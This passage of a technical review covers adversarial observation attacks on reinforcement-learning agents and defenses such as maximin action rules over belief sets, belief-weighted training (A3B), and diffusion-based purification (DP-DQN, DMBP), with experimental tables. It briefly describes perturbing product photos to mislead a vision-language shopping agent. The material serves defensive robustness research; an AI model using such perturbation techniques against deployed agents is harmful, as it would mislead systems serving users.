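Venkatesh and colleagues trained a second kind of Q-function with "pessimistic behavior, greedy target" (PB-GT). During training, a PB-GT agent faces an attacker, tracks a belief set and acts by the maximin rule, just as the fully pessimistic agent does, but it learns from the ordinary Bellman target. They then tested all four combinations of Q-function and action rule.

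Venkatesh and colleagues ran their main test on the 5 × 5 grid described earlier. The agent loses 1 point per step, gains 10 for reaching the gold and loses 10 for reaching the bomb. An agent trapped in a loop until the 1,000-step limit scores about -1,000. The grid is small enough for the agent to store its Q-values in a table and compute the belief set exactly. They repeated the training with 500 random seeds. Each run had 2,000 episodes of ordinary Q-learning, followed by 500 episodes of fine-tuning with one of the two methods.

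Venkatesh and colleagues also trained 21 attackers by reinforcement learning. Fifteen saw only the true cell. Three of these were trained against each of the four combinations and three against the plain agent. The other six, three for each of the two maximin combinations, also saw which cells were in the agent's belief set. In the table below, "own attackers" is the average return against the three attackers trained for that combination; for the maximin agents, these are the three that saw the belief set. "Worst case" is the lowest return for each seed across all 21 attackers and the no-attack condition, averaged over seeds.

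| Q-function | Action rule | No attack | Own attackers | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | greedy | 7 | -612 | -969 |
| Pessimistic | maximin | -687 | -435 | -744 |
| Pessimistic | greedy | -15 | -690 | -976 |
| PB-GT | maximin | -732 | -611 | -848 |
| PB-GT | greedy | 7 | -564 | -950 |

Switching only the action rule from greedy to maximin improved the worst case on 89.6% of seeds for the pessimistic Q-function and on 76.4% for the PB-GT Q-function. Among agents that used the maximin rule, the pessimistic Q-function beat the PB-GT Q-function on 65.4% of seeds in the worst case and on 79.0% against belief-aware attackers. Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the action rule used at test time and that the pessimistic target adds less.

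The division is less clear in the average returns, where the pessimistic Q-function helps only if the agent also uses the maximin rule. Switching PB-GT from the greedy rule to the maximin rule raises the average worst case by 102 points, and adding the pessimistic Q-function raises it by another 104. In the opposite order, the pessimistic Q-function lowers it by 25 points, and the maximin rule then raises it by 231.

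The PB-GT agents did slightly worse against their own attackers with the maximin rule (-611) than with the greedy one (-564). The grid results therefore rule out the simpler option of learning pessimistically and acting greedily, but they don't show that the maximin rule is enough by itself. The comparison between Q-functions also mixes two effects, because the two training methods lead the agent through different states.

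### Attackers that see the belief set

The full method scored much better when attackers could not see its belief set. Against its own three belief-blind attackers it averaged -159, while the plain agent averaged -612 against attackers of the same kind. Against belief-aware attackers, the full method's average fell to -435. The same change in attackers lowered the average of the PB-GT agent with the maximin rule from -352 to -611.

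Sun and Zheng left open how to design an attacker that manipulates the agent's belief, so BP-DQN's maze scores may be too favorable in the same way.

Even the belief-aware attackers were far from optimal. Each could have brought the full method's average return down to -687, its value with no attack, by reporting the true cell at every step, but they only got it to -435. On 268 of the 500 seeds, the full method's return was lower with no attack than under any of the 21 attackers. The true worst case could be even lower.

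### The cost of caution without an attack

Even without an attack, the full method averages -687, which is lower than the plain agent's average against its own attackers. The Q-function isn't the main problem, because when Venkatesh and colleagues chose actions greedily from the same Q-function at the true cell, the average was -15 and the median was 7, close to the plain agent's 7.35.

The loss comes from the caution described earlier. Even when every report is accurate, the belief set stays three to four cells wide, and the agent often runs out of time because it avoids cells near the bomb.

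Venkatesh and colleagues suggest using the maximin rule only when the belief set is large or the two best greedy actions have similar values. Set size looks like a bad trigger on this grid, because the set was larger without an attack than under one, so the agent would be more cautious when it wasn't under attack. Venkatesh and colleagues also suspect that a one-cell budget is unusually large for a 5 × 5 map, but they haven't tested a larger grid.

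Their continuous version of the grid supports that explanation, though it also differs from the original in other ways. The agent moves half a unit at a time, the attacker can shift each coordinate by a quarter of a unit, and the belief set is a rectangle guaranteed to contain the true position. Over ten seeds, the full method averaged 3.67 without an attack, against 4.08 for a plain DQN. When an attacker searched 32 possible observations at each step for the most damaging one, the full method averaged 1.98 and the plain DQN averaged -20.75. A pessimistic agent that used the whole ε-ball, without history, averaged -26.02. As in the BP-DQN maze, being cautious about every state in the ball worked less well than narrowing the set.

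Venkatesh and colleagues repeated the four-way comparison there on five seeds. Under the search attack, the maximin rule beat the greedy rule on every seed for both Q-functions. With the maximin rule, PB-GT averaged 1.86 and the pessimistic Q-function averaged 0.82, so the pessimistic target brought no measurable benefit.

### A pole, frozen weights and a failed learned belief

The clearest evidence for the action rule comes from CartPole, where an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns one point per step, up to 500. Venkatesh and colleagues took plain DQNs that had never trained under attack and varied only the rule for choosing actions. They represented the belief set as a box in the four-dimensional state space and updated it with the known equations of motion. The maximin rule checked 16 points in this box.

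| Action rule on the same weights | No attack | Random noise | Search attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 500 | 291 | 300 |
| Maximin over random samples from the ε-ball | 500 | 287 | 345 |
| Maximin over the box | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The box agent kept a perfect score on all five seeds at ε = 0.05. Fine-tuning the network's last layer with the pessimistic target, while keeping the same box and rule, lowered the average to 484 under random noise and 459 under the search attack because one seed got worse. The box agent's perfect score doesn't show how much history alone helps, because the agent uses past observations but also checks a regular set of points, while the other maximin agent checks random ones.

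Stronger attacks on the pole's angle and angular velocity showed the limits of the box agent's robustness. Venkatesh and colleagues tried nine constant shifts of these two readings and kept the worst result for each seed. At ε = 0.05, the box agent averaged 429 and the greedy agent 179. In a smaller test with two seeds, the box agent fell to 140 at ε = 0.10 and 9 at ε = 0.15, where the greedy agent scored 17. The learned attackers add little evidence because they never made the pole fall while training against the box agent with frozen weights, so they had no signal to learn from.

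Venkatesh and colleagues also tried a learned belief on CartPole, using a particle network like BP-DQN's. Without an attack, it scored 132, compared with 499 for the plain agent. Against attackers trained for each agent, it scored 11 and the plain agent scored 113. Acting greedily on its weights raised the score without an attack to 334, so the maximin rule over the learned particles caused much of the drop from the plain agent's score. They replaced the learned belief with the box, but this one failed attempt may reflect poor settings.

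Their study therefore does not reproduce BP-DQN. It omits the original particle network, the 10 × 10 maze and Atari, and it does not compare against trained defenses such as SA-DQN. Every gain it reports for the maximin rule comes from a set guaranteed to contain the true state. The evidence that a learned set can also produce such gains is still Sun and Zheng's maze experiment, with ten episodes per condition.

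### Weighing likely states instead of assuming the worst

Another way to limit excessive caution is to give some candidate states more weight than others. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, do this during training. Their adversarial counterfactual error is V(s̃) − U(b). V(s̃) is the return the policy would get if the observation s̃ were true and nobody attacked. U(b) is the return it gets under attack, where b assigns a probability to each possible true state. A small error means that the attack reduces the policy's return only slightly.

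The agent can't compute this difference directly, so it learns a substitute that adds up differences in reward:

δ(s̃, b) = R(s̃, a) − R(b, a) + γ · E[ δ(s̃′, b′) ]

R(b, a) is the average reward for action a over the states in b, and s̃′ and b′ are the next observation and belief. An action adds to δ when it would pay well if the observation were true but pays badly in the states the agent considers likely. Belaire and colleagues proved that

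| V(s̃) − U(b) − δ(s̃, b) | ≤ γKΞ/(1 − γ)

K is the highest value of any state without an attack. Ξ is an upper bound on how far the next observation's distribution under attack can differ from the one the agent would expect if it trusted the current observation. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. At γ = 0.99 the right-hand side is 99KΞ, which exceeds K once Ξ passes about 0.01. In a deterministic environment, even a slightly false observation can make Ξ equal to 1. The paper's appendix gives a version based on the distance between states, which is more useful where values change smoothly. With either version, the practical case for δ rests on experiments.

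Training then rewards the policy for high returns and penalizes it for high δ. In the version built on PPO, a common method for training a policy directly, the program subtracts 0.2 · δ from its estimate of how good each action was. A heavier penalty did not make the policy more robust. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, raising the factor from 0.2 to 0.5 lowered the score from 5,538 to 4,286 without an attack and from 4,986 to 4,021 under attack.

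### Which states count as likely

A probability for each true state requires some assumption about the attacker. Belaire and colleagues assume that the attacker tries to change the agent's choice of action as much as possible. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Their more successful method, A3B, gives each candidate s in the ε-ball a score:

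z(s) = KL( π(s̃) ‖ π(s) ) / KL( π(ν(s)) ‖ π(s) )

Here π(s) is the policy's distribution over actions at s, and ν(s) is the most disruptive observation that a 50-step PGD attack can find from s. A score near 1 means the observation s̃ is about as disruptive as an attacker in state s could manage. A score near 0 means the attacker could have chosen a much more disruptive observation, so s is less likely to be the true state. The probability of s is proportional to e^z(s). A simpler version, A2B, uses only the divergence between π(s) and π(s̃).

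Consider the earlier example of an action worth 5, 4 and -2 in three candidate states, where a cautious alternative is worth 2 in each. A plain average favors the first action, at about 2.3. But the observation is a useful attack only if the third state is the true one, since the first action is already best in the other two. With scores of 0, 0 and 1, the third state gets a probability of 58% and the weighted average falls to about 0.8, so the cautious action wins. (A3B applies its weights to rewards during training, but the effect is similar.)

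The weighting is mild, however. If PGD finds the most disruptive observation, every score lies between 0 and 1, and no state can be more than e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as another. Belaire and colleagues sample ten candidates, so no candidate can receive more than 23% of the weight. With more candidates, a single dangerous state has less influence, whereas under the maximin rule it can determine the action by itself.

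These beliefs use only the current observation, so they do not track the state over time. They are used only to train the networks. The PPO agent chooses actions using only its policy network, so it counts as a trained defense. The DQN version subtracts a learned estimate of δ from each action's Q-value.

### Does the weighting work?

Belaire and colleagues averaged results over five trained policies, with 50 test episodes each. The table compares A3B with plain PPO and WocaR on HalfCheetah and on Hopper, a one-legged robot. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack, from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper, changes the agent's action distribution as much as it can.

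| Agent | HalfCheetah, no attack | MAD | PA-AD | Hopper, no attack | MAD | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5,794 | 1,491 | -388 | 4,128 | 1,110 | 167 |
| WocaR | 5,220 | 3,530 | 4,148 | 3,136 | 1,510 | 2,387 |
| A3B | 5,538 | 4,986 | 4,478 | 3,766 | 3,370 | 2,580 |

A3B's clean reward was 4% lower than plain PPO's on HalfCheetah and 9% lower on Hopper, and it beat WocaR in every column. But MAD behaves almost exactly as A3B's belief assumes an attacker will. Against PA-AD, which plans ahead and was trained against the finished policy, A3B's lead over WocaR shrank from 1,456 points to 330 on HalfCheetah and from 1,860 to 193 on Hopper. A3B kept most of its lead on two other robots, Walker2d and Ant. The assumption about the attacker seems to help even when it is wrong, though sometimes by much less.

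The Atari results are harder to trust. Belaire and colleagues report that A3B, RADIAL and WocaR scored 21, 21 and 20 in Pong under PGD at ε = 0.1, which is about 25/255. Sun and Zheng measured -21 for both RADIAL and WocaR under PGD at only 15/255. Unless the two groups scaled the pixels differently, Belaire and colleagues' attack must have been much weaker.

Belaire and colleagues argue against worst-case reasoning partly because CARRL scored only 13 in Pong without an attack, while A3B scored 21. CARRL is an extreme example, since it takes a conservative bound over the whole ε-ball and never uses history to rule out states. They did not test BP-DQN or any other agent that applies the maximin rule to a shrinking belief set. Their results therefore favor A3B over an agent that guards against every state in the ball, but don't show whether A3B would beat one that guards only against the states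 in a well-tracked belief set.

Adding history to A3B, using the last two observations and a recurrent network, raised the HalfCheetah score under MAD only from 4,986 to 5,002, while the number of combinations to weigh grew with every added observation. This doesn't contradict the large effect of history in the maze and grid tests, because the agent in those tests used the environment's dynamics or a learned model of them to narrow the set of possible states while acting. A3B with two observations still scores candidates by how much they would change the policy's action and has no step that removes states the agent could not have reached.

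A3B may have an advantage when the defender underestimates the attacker's budget, because it never rules out a state at run time. Belaire and colleagues trained it with candidates from a ball of radius 0.1 and tested it on HalfCheetah under larger MAD attacks. It averaged 4,986 at ε = 0.15 and 4,907 at ε = 0.2, then fell to 3,896 at ε = 0.3. The standard deviation rose from 41 at ε = 0.15 to 1,477 at ε = 0.3.

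## Cleaning a single image with a diffusion model

In the maze, the agent could be at almost any pair of coordinates, so a false position looks just like a real one. A game screen, by contrast, can show only a tiny fraction of all possible pixel patterns, and adding noise to a real screen nearly always produces an impossible one. A generative model trained on real screens can therefore remove much of the noise before the policy uses the image. Sun and Zheng applied this idea to Atari games in diffusion-assisted pessimistic DQN (DP-DQN), which cleans each observation without using earlier ones.

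### Why a cleaner can recover the true screen

Sun and Zheng call a state valid if some policy could reach it from the start of the game. In Pong, the pixels of the white bar are normally all at gray level 236. An attack at ε = 15/255 spreads them over levels from 221 to 251, which makes the screen invalid.

Valid screens are rare among possible images. By a rough count, the two paddles, ball and score on a Pong screen can combine in fewer than a trillion ways on the original 160 × 210 display. At ε = 15/255, the ε-ball around a single reduced screen holds up to 31^7,056 images, a number with more than 10,000 digits.

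An attacker could fool a perfect cleaner only if two valid screens were both within ε of the same observation. Those two screens would differ by at most 2ε at every pixel, or 30 gray levels at this budget. The white ball is much brighter than the court, so moving it a few pixels changes some pixel values by more than 30 levels. An attacker with this budget can therefore cover the screen with noise but cannot make a perfect cleaner misplace the ball by that much.

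*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar test for whether an attack changes an image's meaning. The meaning changes if at least one of the valid images closest to the perturbed image is not the true image. In the paper's driving simulator, a PGD attack at 15/255 left visible noise all over the camera image but did not change where the pedestrians appeared.

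No one has a list of all valid screens, so the cleaner must learn from examples. Sun and Zheng did not use DP-DQN in the maze because true and perturbed positions had very similar distributions there, so a generative model had little to correct.

### Autoencoders, principal components and coarser encoding

Several simpler methods also clean observations. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an observation into a short code and rebuilds it, and the rebuilt version tends to lose patterns absent from the training data. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which clean observations vary most and discards variation in all other directions.

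*Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) tests both methods in a highway-driving simulator where the policy's input is 25 numbers rather than an image. It also tests adding random noise, and averaging the outputs of all three methods. The attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the observation in a single gradient step. Each result covers 100 episodes.

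| Condition | Highway reward | Highway collision rate | Merging reward | Merging collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no cleaner | 30.63 | 0.03 | 11.93 | 0.01 |
| FGSM, no cleaner | 5.87 | 0.50 | 2.90 | 0.69 |
| FGSM, random noise | 6.57 | 0.25 | 7.85 | 0.39 |
| FGSM, autoencoder | 6.94 | 0.24 | 7.83 | 0.39 |
| FGSM, principal components | 7.15 | 0.26 | 8.07 | 0.39 |
| FGSM, average of the three | 18.38 | 0.09 | 11.49 | 0.02 |

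On the highway, each method alone recovered little of the lost reward, but their average recovered about half. Mohan and colleagues suggest that the methods make up for each other's failures, but they did not test this directly. The random-noise method leaves the whole perturbation in place, so about a third of it remains in the average even if the other two methods remove it completely. The average may therefore work less well against attacks stronger than single-step FGSM.

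Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, tested coarser encoding as well as autoencoders. They bound the loss of value under attack by

ζ · max ‖T_train(s) − T_test(s̃)‖₂

T_train transforms the observations during training, and T_test transforms them at run time. The maximum is over all states s and all observations s̃ in the ε-ball around s. The constant ζ grows with the policy's sensitivity to its input.

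Two methods can make this bound small. A denoiser leaves training observations unchanged and is meant to recover s from s̃ at run time. Coarse encoding transforms observations during both training and run time, so that s and s̃ often get the same code.

The simplest coarse encoding rounds each coordinate to a grid. If a program sorts gray levels into blocks of 32, Pong's white bar at 236 falls into the block from 224 to 255. An attack that raises it to 251 doesn't change the encoding, but one that lowers it to 221 moves it into the block below. Wider blocks make such crossings rarer but remove more detail. Luu and colleagues also used vector quantization, which replaces the entire state with the nearest entry in a codebook of 100,000 to 500,000 typical states.

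They tested these methods on simulated robots whose states are vectors of numbers. The table gives scores without an attack and under PA-AD attackers that did not take the cleaner into account, averaged over five training runs with 50 episodes each.

| Cleaner | Ant, no attack | Ant, PA-AD | Walker2d, no attack | Walker2d, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,859 | -962 | 6,242 | 1,782 |
| Autoencoder | 6,002 | 1,384 | 6,211 | 3,280 |
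| Rounding | 6,543 | 899 | 6,266 | 5,968 |
| Vector quantization | 4,785 | 4,569 | 5,455 | 5,211 |

Vector quantization was the only method that worked well on both robots, but it reduced Ant's clean reward by 30%. It was also the most robust method when the attacker knew about the cleaner. In that setting, PA-AD lowered the autoencoder's score on Ant to -154 and vector quantization's to 4,103. Luu and colleagues consider vector quantization too slow for Atari screens because finding the nearest codebook entry takes longer as the state gets larger.

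### How a diffusion model removes noise

A diffusion model is a more powerful denoiser. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) introduced the version that DP-DQN uses. A forward process gradually turns an image into noise, and a learned reverse process undoes this.

Let x₀ be a clean image. Each forward step fades the image slightly and adds some Gaussian noise zᵢ:

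xᵢ = √(1 − βᵢ) · xᵢ₋₁ + √βᵢ · zᵢ

The small number βᵢ sets how much noise step i adds. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with β rising from 0.0001 to 0.02, after which almost nothing of the image remains. The steps combine into a single formula, so a program can jump straight to any of them:

xᵢ = √ᾱᵢ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱᵢ) · z, where ᾱᵢ = (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)…(1 − βᵢ)

To train a neural network n, the program picks a clean image, a step number i and random noise z, then uses this shortcut to compute xᵢ. The network predicts the noise from xᵢ and i, and the program adjusts the network to reduce the squared error ‖z − n(xᵢ, i)‖². To predict the noise well, the network must learn what clean images look like, because it has to separate the image from the noise in xᵢ.

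The reverse process then removes a little of the predicted noise at a time:

xᵢ₋₁ = ( xᵢ − βᵢ/√(1 − ᾱᵢ) · n(xᵢ, i) ) / √(1 − βᵢ) + σᵢ · w

Here w is fresh random noise, and σᵢ sets its strength. The program omits this noise from the final step. Because of the noise, the reverse process can produce different images from the same starting point.

The program generates a new image by starting with pure noise and running all 1,000 reverse steps. Purification starts with the perturbed image and runs only the last few steps, because the image still contains most of the information about the true state. Researchers first used this approach to protect image classifiers. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this as purifying the image and then classifying the result.

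The number of reverse steps should roughly match the amount of noise. On Ho and colleagues' schedule, the noise has a standard deviation of about 5.5 gray levels after 10 forward steps and about 14 after 30, which is close to the size of a 15/255 attack. Too few reverse steps may leave some of the attack in place, while too many could alter real details in the image.

A diffusion model learns to remove random Gaussian noise, so it is imperfectly suited to removing noise that an attacker chose to mislead the policy. Adding Gaussian noise to the perturbed image before cleaning makes it more like the model's training data and partly hides the attacker's pattern.

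### DP-DQN step by step

Sun and Zheng built two versions. DP-DQN-O uses the original diffusion model, while DP-DQN-F uses a faster one. Both start with a plain DQN, which plays 30 episodes without an attack to collect clean frames for training the diffusion model. At run time, the agent handles each observation as follows:

1. It receives the perturbed observation s̃.
2. In DP-DQN-F, it adds a small amount of Gaussian noise to every pixel.
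3. It runs k reverse steps of the diffusion model to produce a cleaned image.
4. It repeats the cleaning until it has four cleaned images.
5. It applies the maximin rule to the four images.

The four images take the place of the belief set. As with BP-DQN's 30 predictions, the true state may not be among them, but they give some indication of the cleaner's uncertainty. If the ball is in a slightly different place in each image, the agent looks for an action that works for all four.

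The pseudocode adds noise in both versions, but Sun and Zheng report leaving it out of DP-DQN-O. This is probably because DP-DQN-O's reverse steps are already random, so they can produce four different images without it. The fast model's method comes from a sampler with no randomness after the starting point, so without added noise it would produce the same image four times.

### Training on cleaned frames

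The diffusion model also changes unattacked frames. For example, it may blur an edge or shift a gray level. If the Q-function were trained only on original frames, every image it received at run time would differ slightly from its training frames.

Sun and Zheng therefore clean the true states during training and store the cleaned versions for the Q-function to learn from. In the terms of Luu and colleagues' bound, they apply the same transformation in both phases. The cleaner then only needs to turn the true and perturbed screens into similar images, not restore the original screen exactly. In Pong, Sun and Zheng found that cleaning reduced the distance between the true and perturbed screens at all three budgets they tested.

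The rest of the training follows BP-DQN's, including the simulated PGD attacker, with the cleaned images in place of the predicted states.

The agent can also learn while under attack if there are enough clean frames to train the diffusion model. In one Freeway experiment, Sun and Zheng trained DP-DQN-F's policy under a PGD attack at 1/255 and stored cleaned versions of the perturbed frames instead of the true ones. When tested without an attack, the agent scored 29.4, compared with 31.2 after ordinary training. When tested under PA-AD at 15/255, it scored 23.6, compared with 28.9 after ordinary training.

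### Does the defender need to know ε?

BP-DQN and the exact belief set use ε to determine which states are possible. DP-DQN does not compute an ε-ball at run time, and Sun and Zheng describe it as agnostic to the attack budget. They trained one policy at a budget of 1/255 and used it in all their Atari tests. In Freeway under a 15/255 PGD attack, DP-DQN-O was robust only with enough reverse steps, but extra steps did not lower its score. A defender who doesn't know ε could therefore set the number of reverse steps, k, high and accept slower play.

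The main tests do not fully support this claim, because Sun and Zheng changed the cleaner's settings to suit the attack. DP-DQN-O ran 10 reverse steps against attacks of size 1/255 and 3/255, but 30 against attacks of size 15/255. For DP-DQN-F in Pong, Sun and Zheng used eight combinations of added noise, step count and model across nine tests. In a real attack, the defender would not know which combination to pick.

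Freeway provides better evidence. DP-DQN-F used the same settings there for budgets of 3/255 and 15/255 and scored between 28.9 and 31.4 in all six tests, so those settings worked at both budgets, at least in that game.

### Shortening the reverse process

Each reverse step requires running the neural network, and the agent must finish cleaning the image before it can act. DP-DQN-F saves time with a method that Salimans and Ho (2022) developed for image generation in *Progressive Distillation for Fast Sampling of Diffusion Models*.

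The method starts with a trained diffusion model as the teacher and a copy of it as the student. The teacher takes two steps from a noisy image, and the student learns to reach the same result in one. The student then becomes the teacher for a new student, and the number of steps halves again. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, describes the aim as following the teacher's path in fewer steps. Salimans and Ho cut the number of steps from as many as 8,192 to as few as four without losing much image quality.

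An ordinary diffusion model would produce worse images if it took larger steps. Many clean images could have led to the same noisy one, so the model predicts their average, which is blurry. The student can make a sharper prediction because the teacher's two steps lead from each starting point to a single result.

Sun and Zheng started with a 1,024-step diffusion model and made versions with 512 steps, 256 steps and so on, down to 8. They trained DP-DQN-F with one step of the 64-step version, which replaces 16 of the original steps. In the tests, DP-DQN-F used one to four steps per image and ran more than ten times as fast as DP-DQN-O.

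### Results in Pong and Freeway

Sun and Zheng compared both versions with plain DQN, SA-DQN, WocaR and RADIAL. They tested each agent against the PGD, MinBest and PA-AD attacks at three budgets, running ten episodes for each combination. The tables give each agent's lowest average score across the three attacks.

| Pong | No attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 3/255 | ε = 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 21 | -21 | -21 | -21 |
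| SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 18.7 | -21 |
| WocaR | 21 | 21 | 19.7 | -21 |
| RADIAL | 21 | 21 | 21 | -21 |
| DP-DQN-O | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 19.3 |
| DP-DQN-F | 20.8 | 18.6 | 20.0 | 18.2 |

In Pong, the three trained defenses do slightly better than DP-DQN at 1/255, where they win every point. At 15/255 they lose nearly every point, while DP-DQN scores between 18.2 and 21 across the three attacks, a gap far too large to be noise.

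DP-DQN-F is less consistent than DP-DQN-O. At 15/255 it scored a perfect 21 under MinBest but about 18 under PGD and PA-AD. Sun and Zheng suspect that distillation lowers the quality of the cleaned images.

In Freeway, the agent guides a chicken across a busy road and earns a point for each crossing.

| Freeway | No attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 3/255 | ε = 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
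| SA-DQN | 30 | 20.1 | 9.5 | 0 |
| WocaR | 31.2 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 21.6 |
| RADIAL | 33.4 | 33.4 | 32.8 | 21.6 |
| DP-DQN-O | 28.8 | 28.6 | 28.3 | 28.6 |
| DP-DQN-F | 31.2 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 28.9 |

In Freeway, an agent that always moves forward, whatever is on the screen, earns about 21 points. Sun and Zheng found that WocaR was doing this at a budget of 15/255, so its score of 21.6 there does not show robustness, even though it is higher than its score at 3/255. RADIAL's identical score suggests that it was doing the same. DP-DQN therefore beats an agent that ignores the screen by about seven points, out of a possible 34 or so.

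At the smaller budgets of 1/255 and 3/255, the trained defense RADIAL beats both versions of DP-DQN. Two other trained defenses, SA-DQN and WocaR, match or beat DP-DQN under PGD but score well below it under PA-AD, even at 1/255.

The 2025 paper by Sun and colleagues reports how often attacks at 15/255 changed DP-DQN's action in Freeway. With the cleaner in place, the agent chose a different action from the one it would have taken on the true screen in 3.2% of steps under PGD, 7.3% under MinBest and 10.3% under PA-AD.

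Four of that paper's six scores for these attacks at 1/255 and 15/255 match the 2024 figures for DP-DQN-F down to the standard deviation, so it is not an independent repeat of the Freeway test. It also adds two simple image changes that are not bound by a small pixel limit. Rotating the screen by one degree lowered DP-DQN's score to 27.2, and a slight shift of the screen lowered it to 26.8. With either change, the agent chose a different action in more than a fifth of steps but usually still crossed the road.

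### The cleaner does nearly all the work in Pong

DP-DQN combines a cleaner, a retrained Q-function and the maximin rule. Sun and Zheng tested how much the parts contribute by running reduced versions of DP-DQN-O in Pong under PA-AD at 15/255.

| Agent | Images used for each action | Pong score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin only | Random samples from the ε-ball | -21 |
| Diffusion only | One cleaned image, with a plain DQN | 18.8 |
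| DP-DQN-O | Four cleaned images, with the maximin rule | 19.3 |

The "maximin only" agent used DP-DQN-O's trained Q-function but lost every point. Almost every sample from the ε-ball is another impossible screen. The Q-function's values for such screens may have little to do with the game, in which case taking the lowest of several does not help.

A plain DQN with a single cleaned image did almost as well as the full method. The 0.5-point difference is within the noise, given standard deviations of 1.6 and 0.8 over ten episodes. In this test, a defender could have added the diffusion model to an existing agent without retraining the agent and kept nearly all of the full method's benefit.

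The result was different in the maze, where an agent acting on a single predicted position did much worse than the full BP-DQN. There, several true positions could have produced the same observation, so it mattered how the agent chose between them. In Pong, the cleaner probably returns four nearly identical screens, so the maximin rule makes little difference. The rule might matter more in a game where the cleaned images often differ. Sun and Zheng ran this comparison in only one game, with one attack and one budget.

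If most of the defense's benefit comes from the cleaner, a simpler cleaner might be enough. Sun and Zheng did not try an autoencoder or coarser encoding in Pong, but *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared cleaners outside reinforcement learning, for a vision-language model that shops on web pages. The model had to choose one of five products, and an attacker who did not know about the defense could change the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255.

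With a diffusion cleaner, the model was 85.0% accurate on 60 attacked pages. With JPEG compression, coarser gray levels or added noise, it was at most 40.0% accurate, at settings that lowered accuracy on clean pages no more than the diffusion cleaner did. Very strong JPEG compression raised this to 68.3%, but lowered accuracy on clean pages by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for the diffusion cleaner. This suggests that diffusion models can be worth the extra computation on images, though these were shopping pages, which are very different from Atari screens.

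### How far the results reach

Ten episodes are enough to establish the gap at 15/255 but not to rank agents whose scores differ by a point or less. Images from Pong and Freeway are also easy to clean because both games have a fixed background and a few simple moving objects. Thirty episodes can therefore cover much of what the screen might show, whereas images from a camera on a moving car vary far more.

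The setup of the comparison at 15/255 also favors DP-DQN. Sun and Zheng trained SA-DQN and WocaR with the default settings from the original papers, which were designed for small attack budgets, and used ready-made RADIAL models. They trained DP-DQN's policy at 1/255 too, but adjusted its cleaner for the larger attack. The trained defenses might do better if they were prepared for 15/255, although Sun and Zheng's explanation that the network bounds become too loose is some reason to doubt it.

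The attacks may also have been too easy to defend against. The PGD attacker in DP-DQN's training pseudocode targets the greedy rule on the uncleaned image and does not account for the diffusion model. DP-DQN also fails against realistic false scenes, which contain no visible noise for a cleaner to remove.

Cleaning can also remove small details that the agent needs. Lin and colleagues measured this on photographs containing text. Their diffusion cleaner lowered accuracy by 4.0 percentage points when it worked at the photo's full resolution, but by 35.7 when it first shrank the photo to 256 × 256 pixels. The ball in Pong is only a pixel or two wide on an 84 × 84 screen, yet DP-DQN-O's score fell by only about one point without an attack. In Freeway it fell by more than five. Details lost in cleaning may partly explain this drop, but the maximin rule could also have made the agent too cautious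 about crossing.

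## Reconstructing the true state from recent history

DP-DQN cleans each screen using only that screen and what its diffusion model has learned about real screens. This works in Pong but would not work for a robot that observes joint angles and speeds. If an attacker changes a knee angle from 0.50 to 0.55 radians, the false posture is just as possible as the true one. Earlier readings can expose the change. If the knee was at 0.48 one step ago and the last motor command should have moved it by 0.02, a reading of 0.55 is probably about 0.05 too high.

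*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that an agent can potentially earn more reward than any memoryless policy by exploiting patterns in the sequence of observations. BP-DQN turns such a sequence into 30 guesses about the true state. The diffusion-based methods DMBP and CaDiff instead reconstruct a single state, which the policy treats as the true one.

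### DMBP step by step

Yang and Xu (2024), in *DMBP*, built their "diffusion model-based predictor" for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded episodes and never acts in the environment during training. It therefore cannot train against a live attacker. Yang and Xu leave the policy unchanged and clean its observations at run time:

1. The program takes the perturbed observation s̃ₜ, the agent's last action aₜ₋₁ and the last four states as DMBP reconstructed them.
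2. It scales s̃ₜ by √ᾱₖ, which treats the observation as a clean state after k forward steps of a diffusion process.
3. It runs k reverse steps. The noise-predicting network receives the last action and the reconstructed history as extra inputs at every step.
4. It repeats the reverse process 50 times in parallel, with different random noise, and averages the results to get ŝₜ.
5. The policy chooses an action for ŝₜ, and the program adds ŝₜ to the history.

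DMBP's diffusion process has only 10 steps, compared with 1,000 in Ho and colleagues' process, because DMBP never has to generate a state from pure noise. Together, the 10 forward steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.16, slightly more than the largest noise in Yang and Xu's main tests.

DMBP makes two assumptions that favor the defender. The first is that the agent knows the initial state of each episode exactly, so the history starts out correct. The second is that the training data is clean. *ADG* (2025) aims to remove this second limitation by repairing corrupted datasets.

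### How reconstruction errors build up

DMBP relies on its own earlier output, so a mistake at one step can cause another at the next. A simplified model shows when this gets out of hand. Suppose the state is a single number, and the cleaner mixes a prediction from its last reconstruction with the new observation, giving the prediction a weight λ. If the dynamics multiply any error by g per step, and the attacker adds uₜ to the observation, the reconstruction error is

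eₜ = λ · g · eₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) · uₜ

Errors fade if λg is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. For a falling pole, g is above 1 because two slightly different angles move apart as it falls. With g = 1.2 and λ = 0.9, an error doubles about every nine steps. With λ = 0.5, the error shrinks by 40% per step.

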